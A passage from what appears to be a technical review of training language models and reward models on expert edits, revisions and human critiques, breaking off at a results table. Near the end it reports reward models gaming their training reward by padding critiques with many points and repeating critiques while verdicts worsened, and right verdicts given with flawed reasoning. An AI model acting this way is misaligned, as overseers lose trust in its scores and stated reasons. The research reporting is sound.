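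*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes another way DPO can fail. In the paper's simplified model, which ignores word order, DPO moves probability towards strings made up only of the words that most distinguish the preferred text. In the example, such a string would be "paracetamol" over and over. The repetition that Misra and colleagues saw looks similar, but they did not investigate its cause.

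### Training only on the changed words

Another option is to calculate the loss only on the words the editor changed. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 123,518 corrected translations from the software company SAP. In each one, a translator had replaced a technical term with another that suited the context better. "Transfer", for example, had 27 possible German translations.

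Ordinary SFT on the corrected translations raised the share of correct terms from 36.1% to 53.7%, but the model still made the same mistake as the original translation 34.4% of the time. Further SFT on the terms alone raised the share of correct terms to 56.1%, and combining this with whole-sentence SFT and two preference losses gave 56.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating the full corrections, and the preference losses added little.

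Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*. They trained Qwen3-32B to obey instructions about its written reasoning, such as writing it in Chinese or using only capital letters. An editor found the first violation and replaced as little text as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model then continued from the correction, and these steps repeated until the text complied.

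Before training, the model followed 13% of such instructions. SFT on the whole corrected texts raised this to 40%, and training on only the replaced tokens, with a penalty for drifting on the other tokens, raised it to 87%. Training the model to imitate complete GPT-5 answers raised it to 92%, but lowered accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems from 61% to 43%. Training on only the replaced tokens lowered that accuracy to 57%.

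Scripts and GPT-5 made the edits, and the rules were easy to check. Also, when an expert revises a finished answer, the model does not rewrite the text that follows each correction. Later sentences may therefore depend on both the expert's changes and the model's original wording, which makes it harder to tell which words make the correction.

### Contrastive revisions and anchored preference optimisation

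Developers were training models on revisions well before these experiments. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, had a language model make answers safer by revising them according to written principles. Meta used human revisions in developing its Llama 3.1 models. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) observes that Meta's process seems to have aimed for large improvements in quality.

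D'Oosterlinck and colleagues wanted revisions that changed as little as possible, so that the differences between the original and the revision would show what made one better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo revised the answers. For comparison, the researchers built other sets of pairs from the same prompts. In one, GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of Llama's answers. In another, it wrote its own answer instead of revising Llama's.

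They also introduced anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses that specify whether each text should become more or less likely. Writing r for β log(π / π_ref), the quantity that DPO calculates for each text, two versions are:

- APO-zero: L = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)
- APO-down: L = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected text's probability more. APO-down suits cases where the model already writes better answers than the preferred text, because raising the probability of that text would make the model worse.

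In the aspirin example, the fall in paracetamol would add about 0.01 to the APO-zero loss, but the fall in ibuprofen would still subtract about 0.06. APO-zero therefore discourages this kind of failure without ruling it out.

The next table gives the change in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45%. The overlap column shows the share of distinct tokens in a pair that appear in both texts.

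| Preferred text | Overlap with the other text | SFT | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better of two Llama answers | 39% | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision | 43% | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's new answer | 24% | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred text in both of the last two rows, so its greater ability cannot explain why revisions did much better than new answers under APO-zero and DPO. Under SFT, new answers did better than revisions.

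The advantage of revisions over ordinary preference pairs is less certain. Each figure comes from the best of 18 saved versions of the model, chosen by its score on the same benchmark. The average gain for revisions with APO-zero was 2.93 points. On a later edition of the benchmark with different questions, training on revisions raised the score by 5.95 points, and training on pairs of Llama answers raised it by 5.35.

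The revisions also overlapped with the originals only slightly more than two Llama answers did with each other, so the edits were not especially small. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also adds a remark about the city's fame as a culinary capital. A preference loss would reward the remark along with the correction.

Later work has used parts of this idea. Huang and Goyal's *DCRM* (2025) proposes a score that favours preference pairs with a large difference in quality and a small difference in text, and higher-scoring pairs tended to train models better. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes pairs that differ by a single phrase or token, and uses APO-zero because DPO can make the preferred text less likely in such cases. *EngGPT2* (2026) uses APO without revisions,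 pairing answers from a large model with answers from a small one.

### When the model has overtaken the revision

Expert revisions can go out of date. Translators at Amazon had corrected the output of older systems, but the company then moved to a stronger model whose translations were often better than the corrections. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (*StalePO*, 2026) still tried to use the old corrections, which followed the company's style guide better than the new model's translations did.

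They trained the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS on about 24,000 English–Hindi corrections, selected for improvements in style and punctuation. A language model then checked translations for seven kinds of fault. The share that passed every check changed as follows:

| Method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SFT | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| APO-down | +0.6 |
| APO-down with an anchor | +7.4 |
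| StalePO | +14.9 |

The anchor penalizes the model for becoming less likely to write its own earlier answer. Without the anchor, APO-down pushed the model away from its good translations as well as the outdated ones. StalePO also limits how far the probabilities for each next token can drift.

Professional translators who checked 2,000 of the segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points. But fewer translations passed the accuracy check, because the model sometimes simplified text it should have left alone. In English–Turkish, where the researchers had not selected the corrections for style, StalePO gained 4.6 points. Dhaipule and colleagues say developers should still train the model to imitate the revised text when it is better than what the model writes.

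A pharmacist's revision of an early model's answer may contain one vital correction but be written less well than the current model's answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the revision would teach the current model both the correction and the worse prose, so a developer reusing it has to find out whether the revision or the current model's answer is better overall before choosing a loss.

### Revision models that learn to copy

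In the setups described so far, the trained model writes an answer from the prompt alone. A revision model also receives an existing answer and critiques of it, and has to write an improved version. Because the original answer is in the input, the model can copy it instead of improving it.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on HelpSteer3's revisions, the model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critiques pointed out clear faults. Every human revision in the training data had changed the original answer.

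Their tentative explanation is that SFT calculates the loss token by token. Human editors keep most of the original wording, especially at the start, so copying gives a low loss on most tokens. Wang and colleagues had the model always pick the most likely next token, which may have made this worse. Suppose the original text wrongly says "ibuprofen", and the model gives a probability of 0.40 to copying the word, 0.25 to "paracetamol", 0.20 to "acetaminophen" (another name for the same drug) and 0.15 to "a". A change is more likely than not, but "ibuprofen" is still the most likely single word, so the model would copy the error.

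They repaired the fault with a reward model and reinforcement learning:

1. For each of the 3,274 answers that had both a good and a bad human revision, they added an absent revision, which was just the original answer.
2. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model to score the good revision above both the bad one and the unchanged answer. Both comparisons went into the same training batch.
3. The revision model wrote several revisions of each new example, and reinforcement learning favoured those that the reward model scored above the average of the others, much as in GRPO.

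After 45 updates, the model no longer returned unchanged answers. Its revisions became about 14% longer, but its benchmark scores barely moved, so there is little evidence that the extra changes were improvements. Training the revision model only on changed words, as Yakovleva and colleagues did with reasoning, might also discourage copying, but they did not try it on this task.

Training on these revisions may also have made the reward model favour changes too strongly. HelpSteer3's editors did not work on answers that most critics had rated perfect, so the training data had no examples where the right revision was to change nothing. Because the good revisions were the ones that followed the critiques, the training could also favour acting on a mistaken critique over keeping sound advice in the original answer.

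## Can a reward model learn expert taste from edits?

HelpSteer3's reward model only had to compare revisions of the same answer, but Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted reward models that could judge any short piece of writing. They trained their Writing Quality Reward Models on LAMP, the collection of AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had revised. Prose has no single correct version to check against, so the models could learn what the writers valued only from their edits and scores.

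### From edits to training examples

The researchers used 1,000 LAMP pairs for training. In one pair from the collection, an AI model describes a driver waiting for a phone call in heavy rain, and the writer's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0 after the edits. A pair like this gives four training examples:

- Original first, edited version second: the second is better.
- Edited version first, original second: the first is better.
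- The original alone: the score is 3.3.
- The edited version alone: the score is 7.0.

Including both orders prevents a model from doing well by always picking the same position. A model can learn an absolute scale from the scores, but not from the comparisons. The researchers trained separate models on the comparisons, on the scores, and on both.

Three of the ten models started from ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model that reads text but does not generate it. An added layer turns the model's representation of a paragraph into a score between 1 and 10. Training minimises the squared difference between this score and the writer's, so predicting 5.3 for the original paragraph above would give a loss of (5.3 − 3.3)² = 4. The other seven models started from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and generated their verdicts as text.

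Four of the Llama models also trained with the rationales Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated for LAMP. Two received a rationale with each training example but none during the tests. The other two learned to write a rationale along with the verdict.

### Accuracy on the writing benchmark

To test the models, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five existing sets of comparisons into a benchmark of 4,729 judgements. Four of the sets include every pair in both orders, so the benchmark has 3,344 different pairs.

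| Test set | Different pairs | Texts | Basis for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 560 | Fiction by award-winning authors and AI imitations | The author's text counts as better |
| Art or Artifice | 72 | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | Experts' rankings |
| LAMP test set | 603 | AI paragraphs and edited versions | Writers' rankings |
| Style Mimic | 150 | Paragraphs by award-winning authors and writing students' imitations | The author's text counts as better |
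| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two chatbot answers | Votes by members of the public |

The next table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would score 50%. The edit-trained model, the best of the ten, is a ModernBERT model trained on both comparisons and scores. Pangram is a commercial program that detects AI-written text, and Skywork is a general reward model.

| Test set | Edit-trained model | Pangram | o3 | Skywork | GPT-4o |
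|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 90.3 | 7.5 |
| Art or Artifice | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 68.1 | 56.2 |
| LAMP test set | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 37.8 |
| Style Mimic | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 60.5 | 40.9 |

These results date from April 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models than o3 and GPT-4o. o3 already matched or beat the edit-trained model on three of the five sets, and the edit-trained model's lead came from the other two, Synthetic Mirror and the LAMP test set. The average gives each set equal weight, whatever its size. Without Synthetic Mirror, the edit-trained model would average 67.9% and o3 63.5%.

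GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, far below chance, choosing the AI imitation over the published author's writing more than nine times in ten. A developer who used it as a reward model would be training for the style that LAMP's writers were trying to remove. Adding five examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised its average to 54.3%, but further examples did not help.

Rationales helped the Llama models. Among those trained on comparisons alone, average accuracy rose from 57.6% without rationales to 70.2% with rationales in the input, and to 67.3% when the model wrote its own. But more than half of the 12.6-point gain came from the 72 pairs in Art or Artifice. On the LAMP test set, which is closest to the training data, accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.9%.

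### Judging quality or detecting AI

In every training pair, the worse text is raw AI output and the better text is the same output after a person edited it. A model could therefore do well in training by learning to recognise AI writing, without learning anything else about quality. Pangram's results help test whether this happened, because they show how well AI detection alone can pick the better text in each set.

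Pangram and the edit-trained model both scored almost perfectly on Synthetic Mirror, so detecting AI text is enough to do well there and the result is no evidence of taste. Art or Artifice is only slightly more informative. Each of its 12 prompts has one human story and three AI stories, so half of the pairs include a human story. A detector that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score 75% on average, close to Pangram's 72.6%. If the edit-trained model also got them all right, its overall score of 80.6% would mean it got about 61% of the other 36 pairs right, and 36 pairs are too few to rule out luck.

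The LAMP test set is better evidence. All of its texts began as AI drafts, and the edit-trained model beat Pangram by 16 points on 603 pairs, too large a difference to be chance. The model may still have learned to judge how AI-like a paragraph is, but more finely than Pangram can.

Style Mimic contains no AI text, so a model that only detects AI writing should do no better than chance. The detector Pangram scored 47.3%, while ModernBERT trained on the edits scored 67.3%. This is the strongest evidence that the edits teach more than detection, but the result depends heavily on which model is trained. The seven Llama models trained on edits scored between 35.6% and 54.3% on Style Mimic. The best of them overall got every Synthetic Mirror pair right but only 43% of the Style Mimic pairs, much as a detector would. ModernBERT may also have seen the award-winning authors' paragraphs in its original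 training data, which could have raised its score.

Both Pangram and the edit-trained model were near chance on LM Arena. Detecting AI text helps little there because AI wrote both answers, but expert taste may not help much either. In a separate experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that general readers barely agreed about writing quality (kappa of 0.08), while readers with creative writing training agreed more (0.41). LM Arena votes are still used to test writing judgement, for example in *EnGRICH* (2026), but a low score on them is weak evidence that a model lacks expert taste.

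Detection therefore cannot fully explain the edit-trained model's results. The model may still rely on it when only one of the two texts is human-written, and the benchmark cannot distinguish detection from taste in those cases.

When the researchers applied a writer's edits to a paragraph one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit. The reward model therefore responds to small changes, but each edit may also make the paragraph look less like AI writing, so the result doesn't settle whether the model learned expert taste.

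The researchers also acknowledged that a model trained on edited AI paragraphs does not fully learn to reward better human writing. They added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each scored 7.5. After retraining, the median score was 8.9 for award-winning authors and between 4.8 and 6.6 for AI models given short prompts. But every added human paragraph had a high score, so recognising human authorship would have been an even better way to predict scores in training than before.

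A more informative test would include bad human prose and excellent AI prose. The experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon produced some excellent AI prose. Several AI models and writers from leading creative writing programmes wrote short passages in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Pangram flagged 97% of the AI passages that came from ordinary prompting, and readers with creative writing training strongly preferred the human ones. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works. Pangram flagged only 3% of the new passages, and the same group of readers chose the AI passage about 58% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal, with experts choosing the human writing 83% of the time before fine-tuning and the AI writing 62% of the time after it.

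Recognising AI writing is thus a good guide to quality only while AI writing has recognisable faults. With ordinary prompting, trained readers liked a passage less the more confidently Pangram flagged it as AI-written, and features such as the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. LAMP's writers also marked clichés as faults, so a reward model that learned to penalise them would be partly detecting AI and partly applying the writers' taste.

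### Newer judges

More recent general models still tend to favour AI writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removed sections from well-written academic papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements. As judges, the same two models preferred the AI section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they instead scored each section against criteria that GPT-5.6 had helped generate, the AI section always got the higher score.

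The original sections counted as better because experts wrote them, so some of these choices could have been reasonable. But *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a bias using human ratings as the standard. Human evaluators rated human and AI stories about equally on most dimensions, while a language model's scores were systematically higher for the AI stories.

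Newer judges also struggle when AI wrote both texts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, in English and Chinese, scored by trained annotators. The researchers removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. General models averaged 53.9% accuracy and conventional reward models 52.7%. Claude 4 Opus reached 61.0% on the English pairs, according to *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

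One generative reward model scored 81.8% in English, but two others from the same family scored 56.8% and 62.5%, so writing out reasons before the verdict does not by itself ensure a high score. The comparison did not include the edit-trained models, but these pairs would be a good test of them because they contain no human text to detect.

Li and colleagues improved their judges without collecting edits or new annotations. Their method searches for criteria that give expert writing higher scores than AI writing:

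1. A language model follows a set of instructions to write scoring criteria for a missing section.
2. A judge uses the criteria to score the original section and an AI-written one.
3. Another model sees the difference in scores and the cases where the AI section won, then rewrites the instructions to widen the gap.

The expert's average lead over the AI rose from −4.2 points to +2.76 on papers held out from this process. The early criteria had rewarded sections that tried to cover the whole paper, while the later ones rewarded sections that were selective and concise. People can read these criteria and look for shortcuts, which is much harder with ModernBERT's internal calculations.

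As with the LAMP models, the method may teach a model to detect AI text rather than judge quality, because the better text in every training pair is human and the worse one is AI. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5.6 with human papers of different quality. The human papers led by 1.39 points when they were high quality, 0.95 when medium and 0.37 when low. A model that only detected AI text would have given all three groups about the same lead. Chakrabarty and colleagues could have run a similar check by including weak human writing.

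Better criteria did not prevent over-optimisation. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B against one set of criteria, its score on that set rose from 8.1 to 11.0, on a scale where the original human sections score 10. Its score on a second set, which it had not trained on, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets brought the second score back to its starting level.

### Choosing the best of 20 revisions

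Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the edit-trained reward model with professional writers, because accuracy on a benchmark does not show that the model's choices improve writing. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing text. For each draft, a version of the same model fine-tuned on LAMP's edits wrote 20 revisions. It listed weak phrases, rewrote them, and put the new phrases into the draft. The reward model then scored every revision.

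Nine writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision of each text without seeing the scores. Three writers ranked each set of three. At $100 per ten sets, the 300 rankings cost about $3,000.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring revision | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| Draft | 2.26 |

The writers agreed with the reward model's order 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when two scores differed by more than a point. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% when it was more than three points. The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank for all three kinds of writing. The preference was clearest in fiction, which makes up most of LAMP.

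These agreement figures should be interpreted carefully because the researchers had already removed any revision that scored below its draft. The reward model therefore never ranked a draft above a revision, and a simple rule of always preferring the revision would have matched many of the writers' choices. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether the removed revisions were really worse, or how a revision chosen from all 20 would have compared with the draft.

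The difference between the highest-scoring and random revisions is more convincing, because the same model wrote both. It suggests that the reward model can identify AI text that professionals prefer. But the reward model may have selected whichever revision looked least like AI writing, and using Pangram to select from the same 20 would have tested that. Length may also have been a cue. In the paper's worked example, the draft scored 3.30, the random revision 4.43 and the highest-scoring revision 6.84, and the highest-scoring revision was clearly the shortest.

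### Edits in other fields

Photo retouching offers a close parallel. *RetouchIQ* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on edits by real users, who were not necessarily professionals. The user's edited photo served as the better image, and the researchers made a worse one by changing or leaving out some of the user's adjustments.

This taught the reward model the wrong contrast. Many of the artificial errors involved a single setting, such as exposure, while the editing model it had to judge made combinations of errors. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the artificial errors with the editing model's own outputs, and report that this improved performance. But the image labelled better now always came from a person and the one labelled worse from the model, which allows the same detection shortcut as LAMP. The labels also penalise the editing model when its edit is as good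 as the user's, even though the researchers argue that different edits can be equally good.

A reward model trained on unfiltered edits could also learn to give higher scores to unsupported detail. Jeong and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine when they used edits to train the model that writes summaries of hospital stays, rather than a reward model. They had GPT-5.5 simulate clinicians' edits by changing AI summaries to match the clinicians' own. Training on all the edits brought new summaries closer to the clinicians' versions but also added unsupported content. Leaving out unsupported edits and those that reflected a clinician's personal style kept much of the improvement and largely avoided adding unsupported content. LAMP's edits may also mix shared standards with the habits of its 18 writers.

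Edited texts also stay close to the drafts they came from. At Amazon, Dhaipule and colleagues found that translators' corrections were closer to the old system's output than to a newer model's translations. When they scored translations by similarity to those corrections, better translations could receive worse scores. LAMP's better paragraphs are edited AI drafts too, so a reward model trained only on them has no examples of writing that is good in ways that editing a draft would not produce.

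## Can human critiques stop a reward model being right for the wrong reasons?

The best writing judge trained on edits gives a score without reasons. A generative reward model writes a critique before its verdict, so people can read its reasons. Those reasons may still be poor, because most training rewards only the verdict. Two methods published in 2026 use human critiques to reward the reasons as well.

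### Reward models that read or write critiques

Before these methods, researchers had mostly used critiques to make reward models more accurate. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model separately critique each answer in 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. They attached each critique to its answer, then trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the combined text. The same language model also critiqued the test answers.

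Whether critiques helped or harmed a reward model depended on their quality. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised a 35-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions from 71.8% to 85.3%, while critiques from a weak 7-billion-parameter model lowered a smaller reward model's accuracy from 54.5% to 43.1%. Critiques did not help a starting model that had already trained on a lot of preference data. Its accuracy on the same questions was 90.3% without critiques and 87.1% with GPT-4 Turbo's.

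This paper is the source of an estimate that one high-quality critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. Training on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave a better overall score than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques, and 200,000 divided by 5,000 is 40. There are several reasons not to apply the figure to human experts:

- Each pair came with two critiques, one per answer, so the value per critique is nearer 20 pairs.
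- The figure depends on who writes the critiques. Those from Command R+, another large model, matched about 90,000 plain pairs, or 18 for each critiqued pair.
- The reward model with critiques also had GPT-4 Turbo's opinion of every test answer, while the one trained on 200,000 pairs had to judge alone.

Ye and colleagues checked whether their reward models were just copying the critic. When Command R+ critiqued and scored the answers itself, it got 36.9% of the reasoning pairs right, compared with 81.4% for the reward model that read its critiques. But a pair counted as right only if the better answer got the higher score on a scale from 0 to 10, so ties probably explain part of the gap.

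Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, had the reward model write its own critiques. In Critic-RM, their method, Llama 3.1 70B wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a pair of answers only if the one people preferred had the higher average score. Llama then either summarised the critiques or ranked them and kept the best two. The researchers trained the reward model first to write critiques and then to predict the reward, because reward models tend to overfit if they see the same pairs more than once.

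Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with ranking on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A standard reward model trained on the same pairs scored 86.4%. The method doesn't need a stronger model to write critiques, so developers could use it on their strongest model.

However, the filter only compares scores with labels. Suppose a critique gives the ibuprofen answer a low score because it is "too brief" and says nothing about bleeding. If people preferred the paracetamol answer, this critique can pass the filter, and the reward model then learns to write similar critiques.

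### Why bad critiques reach right verdicts

A reward model that compares two answers has only two possible verdicts. Suppose it finds the real fault in half of the pairs and judges all of those correctly. In the other half, its critique is about tone and it chooses at random. It will be right 75% of the time, but a third of its correct verdicts will come with critiques that miss the real fault. Outcome supervision rewards all the correct verdicts equally.

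In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a right verdict came with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3's pairs and its annotators' critiques, but they work at Alibaba and are not the team that made HelpSteer3. The table shows their results.

| Model | Right verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% |
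| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model | 44.2% |

On mathematics problems, by contrast, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because a numerical answer is much harder to guess than a choice between two verdicts. Wrong verdicts on HelpSteer3 nearly always came with flawed critiques.

In one of the paper's examples, the worse of two answers about the French Revolution contains historical errors. The reward model chooses the other answer, but its critique describes both as factually correct and cites the chosen answer's structure as a strength. The same reasoning would lead to the wrong verdict if the better-structured answer were the one with the errors. A person who used the critique to check the answers would also conclude that both were accurate.

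Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it overlapped too little with the human one. A critique that gave a different but good reason would count as flawed, so the true rates may be lower.

### Scoring a critique by its overlap with a human one

Their remedy, RM-NLHF, adds this overlap to the reward. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 mini lists the core points in the human critique and in the generated one. A core point is a reason strong enough to justify the verdict by itself. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, that error is the only human point that counts.
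2. GPT-5 mini matches the two lists. Two points match only if they make the same claim about the same answer.
3. Precision is the share of generated points that have a match, and recall is the share of human points that have one. The overlap is their F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
4. The generated critique passes if its F1 score is above 0.5.

A wrong verdict earns 0. A right verdict earns 1, or 1 + λ if the critique passes, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Output in the wrong format earns −1.

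Suppose λ is 0.5 and the reward model judges the same pair four times, reaching the right verdict each time, but only two of its critiques pass. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, and GRPO turns these into advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Under outcome supervision, all four rewards would be 1 and all four advantages 0, so the model would learn nothing from this pair. The critique reward lets the model keep learning from pairs on which it already gives the right verdict.

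A critique receives no credit if the verdict is wrong. When the researchers removed this restriction, average accuracy fell slightly and the overlap with human critiques stopped improving later in training.

The reward model also learned two ways to game its reward during training. At first the researchers rewarded only recall, and the model learned to list a huge number of points so that some would match. F1 discourages this, because every unmatched point lowers precision. But in longer training runs the model learned to repeat the same critique, which raised its reward while its verdicts got worse. The researchers now instruct GPT-5 mini to give any repetitive critique a score of zero.

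### How well the overlap detects sound critiques

To choose this measure, Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 49 generated critiques as correct or incorrect, then compared two automatic checks. In one, a language model judged each generated critique without seeing the human critique. In the other, it calculated the overlap of core points. The table shows how often each check agreed with the researchers' labels.

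| Model doing the check | Direct judgement | Overlap with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

The human critique helped every model, and it helped the weaker ones most. This is encouraging for oversight, because a fairly cheap model with a human critique did better than a much stronger model without one.

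But these figures come from only 49 examples. GPT-5 mini's 85.7% is 42 out of 49, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 93%. The figures also depend on how many of the critiques were sound. GPT-4o mini's 26.5% is far below chance, which suggests that most of the critiques were flawed and that the model approved nearly all of them. If so, rejecting every critique would also have scored well above 50%.

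Even at 85.7% accuracy, about one check in seven is wrong. In RM-NLHF, a sound critique that fails the check loses only the bonus. *R-Align* (2026) uses a stricter rule. A right verdict earns 1 if another model also accepts the critique and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess then earns no more than a wrong verdict, but a right verdict with a sound critique also earns 0 if the checker wrongly rejects the critique.

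*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares critiques in more detail by breaking them into small, specific points. Its rules discard vague remarks such as "needs improvement" and anything that does not describe a problem. They would keep the bleeding risk from the pharmacist's critique and drop the remark that the advice on rest and ice is fine. This removes padding, but also evidence about what the answer got right.

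### Pairs without a human critique

Most preference data has labels but no critiques. In RM-NLHF's main training run, only 36,255 of 164,062 pairs had human critiques, all from HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues tried giving the critique bonus on those pairs and the plain reward on the rest. The results were worse than with no critique bonus at all, which they attribute to the conflict between the two kinds of reward.

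They solved this with an auxiliary model, MetaRM, which predicts the reward a critique would have earned if there had been a human critique to compare it with. MetaRM reads the prompt, both answers and the generated critique, and returns a number. Each step of training then runs as follows:

1. The reward model writes critiques and verdicts for a batch of pairs.
2. For the HelpSteer3 pairs, GPT-5 mini scores the critiques against the human ones.
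3. MetaRM trains on those scores.
4. The updated MetaRM predicts the critique bonus for the other pairs. Only right verdicts can receive it.

MetaRM has to keep training because the reward model's critiques change. When the researchers froze it at the start, its predictions got steadily worse. In another test, they hid half of HelpSteer3's critiques. With the plain reward on the hidden half, a 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 53.5% on seven benchmarks. A frozen MetaRM raised this to 54.9%, and one that kept training raised it to 55.5%.

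In the main run, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% with critique supervision and 61.6% without it, a gain of 1.9 points when calculated before rounding. The paper's average of 64.8% covers only six of the seven benchmarks, which makes the gain look like 3.2 points. Accuracy rose on all seven, with gains ranging from 0.4 points on a test of stories to 3.2 points on RewardBench 2. HelpSteer3's critiques therefore seem to help modestly with other kinds of data. The extra scoring made training about 26% slower.

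A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.4% and 70.1% for two reward models that other teams built from the same base model using outcome supervision. Those teams used different training data, so the gap may not be due to the critiques.

Critique supervision changed the critiques more than it changed the verdicts. It made words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more common, while outcome supervision favoured "comprehensive" and "clear". To test whether the new critiques were more useful, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro edit pairs of answers into one, making only the changes suggested in a critique. On 164 coding problems, the edited answers passed 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with those from outcome supervision, a difference of eight problems.

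They also trained a policy against each reward model. Averaged over four judge models, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons and the other policy won 39.4%, with the rest tied. The RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers does not explain its higher win rate.

### Turning critiques into rubrics

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a pass or a fail, while *EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, keeps the critique's individual points. It starts from 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with labels only.

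1. Qwen3.7-Max, a large language model, turns each human critique into a rubric, which here is a short list of specific claims that a good critique should make. For the warfarin question, one might be "Answer A recommends ibuprofen despite the bleeding risk."
2. A rubric generator learns to write such lists from the prompt and the two answers alone. It can then write rubrics for the 48,000 pairs that have no human critique.
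3. A verifier compares a generated critique with the rubric and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. "Incorrect" means that the critique contradicts the point, for example by calling ibuprofen safe. A vague or partial mention counts as missing.

The critique's score, called Keypoint-F1, is:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of matched points, u the number missing and e the number incorrect. Suppose a critique matches three points, misses one and contradicts one. Its score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. If it had left out the point it got wrong, it would have scored 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

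A right verdict earns 1 + 0.5q, about 1.33 in the first case. A wrong verdict earns 0, however good its critique is.

*EnGRICH* also uses the rubric when the reward model fails completely. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and if all eight reach the wrong verdict, their rewards are equal and it learns nothing. The method then shows the model one of its failed critiques, with the rubric and the verifier's marks, and asks it to try again. The prompt doesn't reveal the right verdict. The new attempt replaces the failed one if its verdict is right, even if its critique is no better, so a lucky guess can still qualify.

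Finally, the rubric generator keeps learning while the reward model trains. It is rewarded when critiques with right verdicts score higher on its rubrics than critiques with wrong verdicts. On the HelpSteer3 pairs, it is also rewarded for ranking critiques in the same order as the rubric from the human critique. On the other 48,000 pairs, its reward depends only on the labels, which is outcome supervision again. A rubric that favoured any feature common in critiques with right verdicts would get a high reward there, whether or not that feature was a good reason for the verdict.

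### What EnGRICH gained

The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B, with each method and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
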